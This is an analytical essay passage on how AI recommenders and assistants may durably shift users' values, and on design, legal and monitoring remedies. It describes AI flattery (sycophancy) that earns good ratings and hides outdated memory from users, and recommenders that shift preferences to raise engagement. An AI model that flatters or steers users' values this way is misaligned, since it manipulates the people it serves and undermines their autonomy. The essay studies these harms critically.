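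The reversal test is a way to check for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad if people came to care more about achievement should ask whether it would be good if they came to care less. If that would be bad too, she needs to explain why people already value achievement the right amount, since most possible amounts are not the best one. In a passage quoted in the online article *Reversal test*, Bostrom and Ord accept that there is often a good explanation.

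A person judges her present mix of values by those same values, so it will tend to look best to her. This explanation doesn't arise in most other cases. For a subjectivist who goes by her present standpoint, it may be a perfectly good answer. A realist can't accept it, because a person with quite different values would find his own mix best for the same reason. The test should therefore most trouble realists, who also have the clearest notion of moral progress.

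Even a realist about values who gives present values no special weight has some reason to be cautious about AI. When a change in values is a by-product of how an AI was trained, nobody proposed it because it looked like an improvement. If she can't tell whether the change leads towards the truth or away from it, she has reason to want to be able to undo it. Another reason for caution is that people have already built their marriages, jobs and friendships around the values they have.

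### Whether AI differs from earlier media

People have long worried about new media. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and American publishers adopted a strict code. The researcher Carol Tilley later found that Wertham had manipulated his evidence. This history is a reason for some scepticism about predictions that chatbots will ruin people's values.

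But a history of exaggerated fears doesn't show that the media had no lasting effects. When the television network Globo spread across Brazil, its soap operas mostly showed small families, and the economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found that women in areas with its signal went on to have fewer children. Plato's king may also have been right that writing would make people memorise less. Hardly anyone now regrets that, but those of us who think writing was worth the loss grew up with books. We are in the position of the island's children, so our contentment is only weak evidence that the change was good.

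The comparison with earlier media is therefore reassuring only if AI resembles them in the ways that matter. Television already reached most homes, so in one sense AI's scale is not new. But an assistant, unlike a soap opera, can also draft people's letters, advise them about their parents and help with their work, so it can affect many parts of life at once, as migration does.

Personalisation is more clearly new, although the evidence that it makes messages more persuasive is weak, as the experiments by Argyle and colleagues suggested. A newspaper can reinforce its reader's opinions, but an assistant can also act for its user, which may be a more important difference than personalisation. Tomašev and colleagues note that when an agent makes choices for its user, its model of her past preferences affects what happens to her. If it keeps declining invitations of a kind she used to dislike,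 she won't discover that she would now enjoy them.

AI also spreads and changes much faster than printing did. Printed books took centuries to reach most Europeans, many of whom could not read, and several generations could see how books affected people before everyone had them. Hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots within a few years, and a company can change how its chatbot behaves for all of them in a day. It can correct a mistake just as quickly, once somebody has found it. But effects on values may take 20 years to show, as on the island, and the argument for waiting depends on people seeing the results before they commit themselves. If nearly every child has an AI tutor before the first group has grown up, people will have lost the option to wait without anyone having decided to give it up.

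## Keeping changes reversible through design and law

Companies and governments could try to keep changes in people's values reversible, but five things can prevent reversal. A change may fade only slowly, or something other than its original cause may now sustain it. The person may now approve of the change, or may want to return to a life that no longer exists. Someone who changed in childhood has no earlier adult values to return to. Most proposals are meant to prevent large changes, and few would help a person who has already changed.

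### Penalising shifts in preferences

Carroll and colleagues propose changing what a recommender's training rewards. Because nobody can list every harmful shift in a user's preferences, they list a few "safe shifts" and penalise departures from them. The two they use are preferences staying where they started and preferences developing as they would under random recommendations.

Let r(u) be the value of the item a user picks, judged by preferences u. The distance from a safe path is r(current) − r(safe), added up over all steps. It is large when people enjoy things that would have meant little to them on the safe path. Training then maximises

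r(current) + ν₁ r(starting) + ν₂ r(random),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the safe paths count. With both at 1, as in the experiment, this equals three times ordinary engagement minus the two distances. Suppose one video is worth 0.9 to a viewer now but only 0.2 and 0.1 on the two safe paths, which makes 1.2. A video worth 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 1.8, so the system recommends that one, although she would enjoy it slightly less.

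On the simulated users described earlier, the penalty had a large effect:

| Preferences used to value the items | RL recommender | RL recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The total was almost as high (15.52) when the researchers trained the recommender only on their learned model of users, so a company might not need to experiment on real people. But engagement fell by 30%, to below the short-sighted recommender's level, and few companies would accept that voluntarily. The recommended items also suited users' earlier tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). The formula allows this because the distance can be negative, which turns the penalty into a reward for serving tastes the user no longer has.

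Choosing which path of preference change to treat as safe is harder. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that protecting only people's starting preferences would keep them from changing. Their ideal is the path a user's preferences would take if the user could see and absorb all the available content. No such user exists, so they substitute random recommendations, but these also changed the simulated users' preferences. The equivalent for a chatbot is even less clear, since people don't want random advice.

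The penalty's main strength is that it doesn't depend on the user's later judgment, so a system can't avoid it by getting the user's approval. The penalty does little for children, who have no settled starting preferences to protect.

### Planning less far ahead

Another option is to stop a system from planning far enough ahead to gain from changing people. A recommender that planned no more than 20 videos ahead would not turn the viewer Ana into a football fan, because showing her football loses clicks over that stretch.

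Optimising a system over a short horizon prevents only influence that takes time to pay off. A short horizon also favours clickbait, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. Even the short-sighted recommender in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues shifted its users' preferences. The remedy looks even weaker for LLMs, because a user's rating of a single reply is about as short a horizon as possible, and flattery still gets good ratings.

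### Conditions on how a person changes

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences. They propose five conditions on how a system may do so, and would let it pursue the user's well-being only in ways that meet all five.

| Condition | What the system must do | A case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between the person's wants, goals, commitments and values | A slave trader whose conscience is starting to trouble him |
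| Reflective endorsement | Limit regret, judged by the person's preferences at the end | Bob, who approves of his conversion once it has happened |
| Bounded influence | Keep the person close to a baseline path | An addict, whose baseline path is itself harmful |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid adding to factual errors that shape preferences | Irene, whose assistant never lied to her |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep options open when it is unclear what the person wants | Someone who would do better to commit herself |

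Bounded influence is the condition that bears most directly on lasting change. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the system and those on the baseline path. There are two limits:

sum of Δ(t) over the whole period ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

The first limit is a budget, B, that counts both the size of a change and how long it lasts. If B is 100 point-weeks, a shift of 10 points that lasts five weeks uses 50, but a shift of 2 points that lasts a year uses 104 and breaks the limit. This makes the limit useful for catching small changes that last, provided somebody keeps measuring after the person stops using the system.

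Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as one on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person is from the baseline at any moment, so a system could use the whole allowance in one conversation. Such a cap could still prevent hysteresis. In the invented example where a person joins a group of like-minded people once a shift passes 15 points, a cap of 14 would have kept the person from joining. Nobody knows where such thresholds are for real people. The formula also compares averages, so a system equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could appear to have no influence.

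Empowerment is the condition that would most help the man who let an AI companion replace his friends and later wanted them back. A companion that met this condition would avoid replacing his friends while it was unclear what he wanted in the long run.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a sketch. They ran no experiments and don't settle on thresholds, a measure of distance or a baseline, though they suggest that the baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor. They also suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. This seems sensible, because an assistant that remembers someone for years can affect far more of her life than a film recommender can.

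### Resetting what has accumulated

On X, the accounts people began to follow under the algorithm may have continued to shape their attitudes. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. That gives people control of the ranking but doesn't change which accounts they follow. A fuller reset would let users restore the list of accounts they followed on an earlier date.

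Assistants accumulate memories of their users. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant that updates its picture of its user faster holds her back less, and clearing an outdated memory should have a similar effect.

The user has to notice that the memory is out of date, though, and flattery can hide this. Tomašev and colleagues give the chance that someone uses her assistant as

exp(−γ(1 − s)d²),

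where d is the gap between her values and the assistant's picture of them, γ is how much a visible gap puts her off, and s is how far flattery hides it. With their default γ of 5 and a gap of 0.5, she uses the assistant 29% of the time if s is 0 and 78% of the time if s is 0.8. In the second case she has little reason to look for a reset button.

Deleting an assistant's memories can also destroy evidence. Its notes from three years ago may be a user's best record of what she once cared about. Moving old memories to an archive that she can read but the assistant can't use would be better, though the company would then have to keep very private material secure for years.

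Resets address changes that depend on what a company stores on its servers. They do nothing for someone who is happy with how she has changed, and they cannot restore lost friendships. Researchers have not yet tested whether restoring an old list of accounts restores old attitudes.

### Breaks from AI and a choice of systems

Regular periods without AI could give people practice in judging for themselves and let temporary shifts in priorities fade before a decision. There is some evidence that such shifts fade, since the one Rahman and colleagues measured had nearly gone by the next task. Someone who has talked through a job offer with a chatbot might therefore wait a day before signing. The evidence for the value of practice is only indirect. Some doctors did worse without AI after getting used to it, but that doesn't show that regular practice would have prevented the decline.

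How often the breaks come could matter a great deal. In the same invented example, if the person skips every fourth weekly conversation, the shift peaks at 15.8 points, enough for him to join the group. If he skips every third, it peaks at 14.0 and he never joins. But a break can't restore a standard that has already changed. Irene could spend a month without her assistant and still judge everything by her new priorities. Unaided practice may be worth more for children, because it lets them form some views before they hear a chatbot's.

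One remedy for whole populations is for people to use a variety of models. Tomašev and colleagues cite a theorem that a group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. If the true answer is 10 and two people guess 8 and 14, their average squared error is 10 and the variance is 9. The group's average guess of 11 has a squared error of 1. If both people had asked the same LLM and guessed 14, the group's squared error would have been 16.

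The theorem applies to questions with a right answer, which questions of value may not have. Variety helps with values in another way, by keeping alternatives in view for people who might want to return to them and for young people who never held them. More brands of LLM may not add variety, though, because the leading ones make almost the same value-based choices. If they did differ, people could pick one whose choices matched their own values.

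### Developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for this. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says models should help users make their own decisions, which includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda". A rule like this covers a chatbot that secretly argues for one side, but it less clearly covers Irene's assistant, which had no agenda and changed her priorities through what it left out.

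Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that a person's reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is of a kind she "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but it is different if she has said that she wants to improve. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and considers supporting a person's growth a sign of real care.

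The guidance on emotional support could help keep changes reversible, because a user who still sees her friends can go back to them. The test of reflection shares a weakness with Christman's theory, since the assistant may have shaped the priorities Irene would use to judge her reliance on it.

Other companies build products on these models and can change some of the rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI explains in its announcement that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, within limits the company sets. Anthropic also lets companies adjust Claude's default behaviour, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. So a companion app may behave quite differently from the well-known chatbot built on the same model.

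OpenAI has measured how well its own models follow the Spec and reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover all kinds of behaviour, so a model could score well and still encourage dependence. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. There seems to be no independent test of whether models follow the companies' rules on influence. The nearest outside evidence is the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues found in leading LLMs, which suggests a gap between what companies want and what their training produces.

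### What the law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The first also requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.

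A slow change in values could escape this in several ways. It may involve hundreds of small decisions, with no particular one to point to. The system may have used no manipulative technique, as with Irene's assistant. It may also be impossible to show that the person would have chosen differently without the system, since people's values change anyway. The requirement of significant harm is probably the biggest obstacle. A court can recognise lost money or a breakdown, but if a woman comes to care more about her career and less about her family, her old and new selves would disagree about whether she was harmed. A passage in the Act's preamble on exploiting vulnerabilities does mention harms that accumulate over time, and this could help in a case about an app that gradually cuts a lonely teenager off from his friends.

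China's rules on human-like AI services, in effect since July 2026, deal with dependence more directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from designing services with the aim of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It also required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors. A regulator could apply rules like these before anyone had proved harm, and people who keep up their social contacts have more to return to if they stop using a service. But the prohibition is weak because it refers to aims. Dependence can be a by-product of training for engagement, so a company may truthfully say that it never intended it.

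Rules for minors mostly limit exposure. Since December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Under a California law in force since January 2026, companion chatbots must remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (August 2026) announced clearer principles for how its models should relate to teenagers.

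An age limit on social media accounts gives children some years to form values with less influence from feeds. It is the only real answer so far to the problem that children have no earlier values to return to. But it doesn't stop a child from confiding in a chatbot. Reminding users every three hours that an AI companion is artificial also seems unlikely to do much, because teenagers who use companions often know this and still feel attached to them.

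### Monitoring that could detect a lasting change

These measures can work well only if somebody finds out which changes last. The most direct method is a long panel study, in which researchers give the same people a values questionnaire every year and record which AI systems they use. A simple comparison between two groups needs about 1,570 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. If a tenth of those remaining drop out every year, 35% are left after ten years, so the study would have to begin with about 4,500 people in each group, which is expensive but possible.

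A panel alone would not show what caused a change, because people choose how much to use AI. Researchers could pay a random group of users to stop for six months, but if nothing changed, the result would be as ambiguous as that of the Meta experiment, which only switched the algorithm off. Researchers would also need to randomly assign some people to start using a system and others to start and then stop. Adults who have never used a chatbot are becoming rare, but nobody has used a new feature, such as long-term memory, before it launches. A company could withhold the feature from a random few per cent of its users for several years.

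Engineers can run some tests before they release a system. They could give an LLM thousands of everyday dilemmas and count how often it mentions careers, family, money or duty. This test would have exposed the lopsided advice of Irene's assistant before she used it. For recommenders, engineers could use the learned user model of Carroll and colleagues to compare likely shifts in users' preferences. A staged release, which gives the system to a small random group first, would catch effects that appear within months.

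Companies replace their LLMs every few months, so a study of effects that take 20 years to appear would produce results about a system that no longer exists. Long studies should therefore look at features that persist from one version to the next, such as memory, flattery and drafting people's messages.

### Whether supervision threatens freedom

Someone could object that this supervision is more dangerous than the influence it guards against. To keep a user within an influence budget, a company would need a running estimate of the user's values and an official view of what those values should be. The estimate would be just as useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate the user. Under the Chinese draft, for example, providers were to guard against dependence, but also to assess users' emotions and train their systems on data in keeping with "core socialist values".

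Companies already influence people and estimate what they want, so a ban on monitoring would mainly keep outsiders from finding out. But the objection is strong against the safe-shift penalty and bounded influence, which require a company to model each user's preferences and choose a path for them. Resets, a variety of models and tests on invented dilemmas don't require anyone to know what a particular user values. Panels do measure people's values, but researchers can use volunteers and publish only averages.

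Suppose a panel found that chatbots were making young people care less about tradition. If the researchers published this, people could argue about it, change how they used chatbots or decide that they didn't mind. If a government instead ordered companies to reverse the trend, it would be steering people's values itself, in a way that would probably be harder to undo. Rules that let people see and reverse what a system has stored about them carry much less of this risk, so there is good reason to try them before any legal limit on how far people's values may change.
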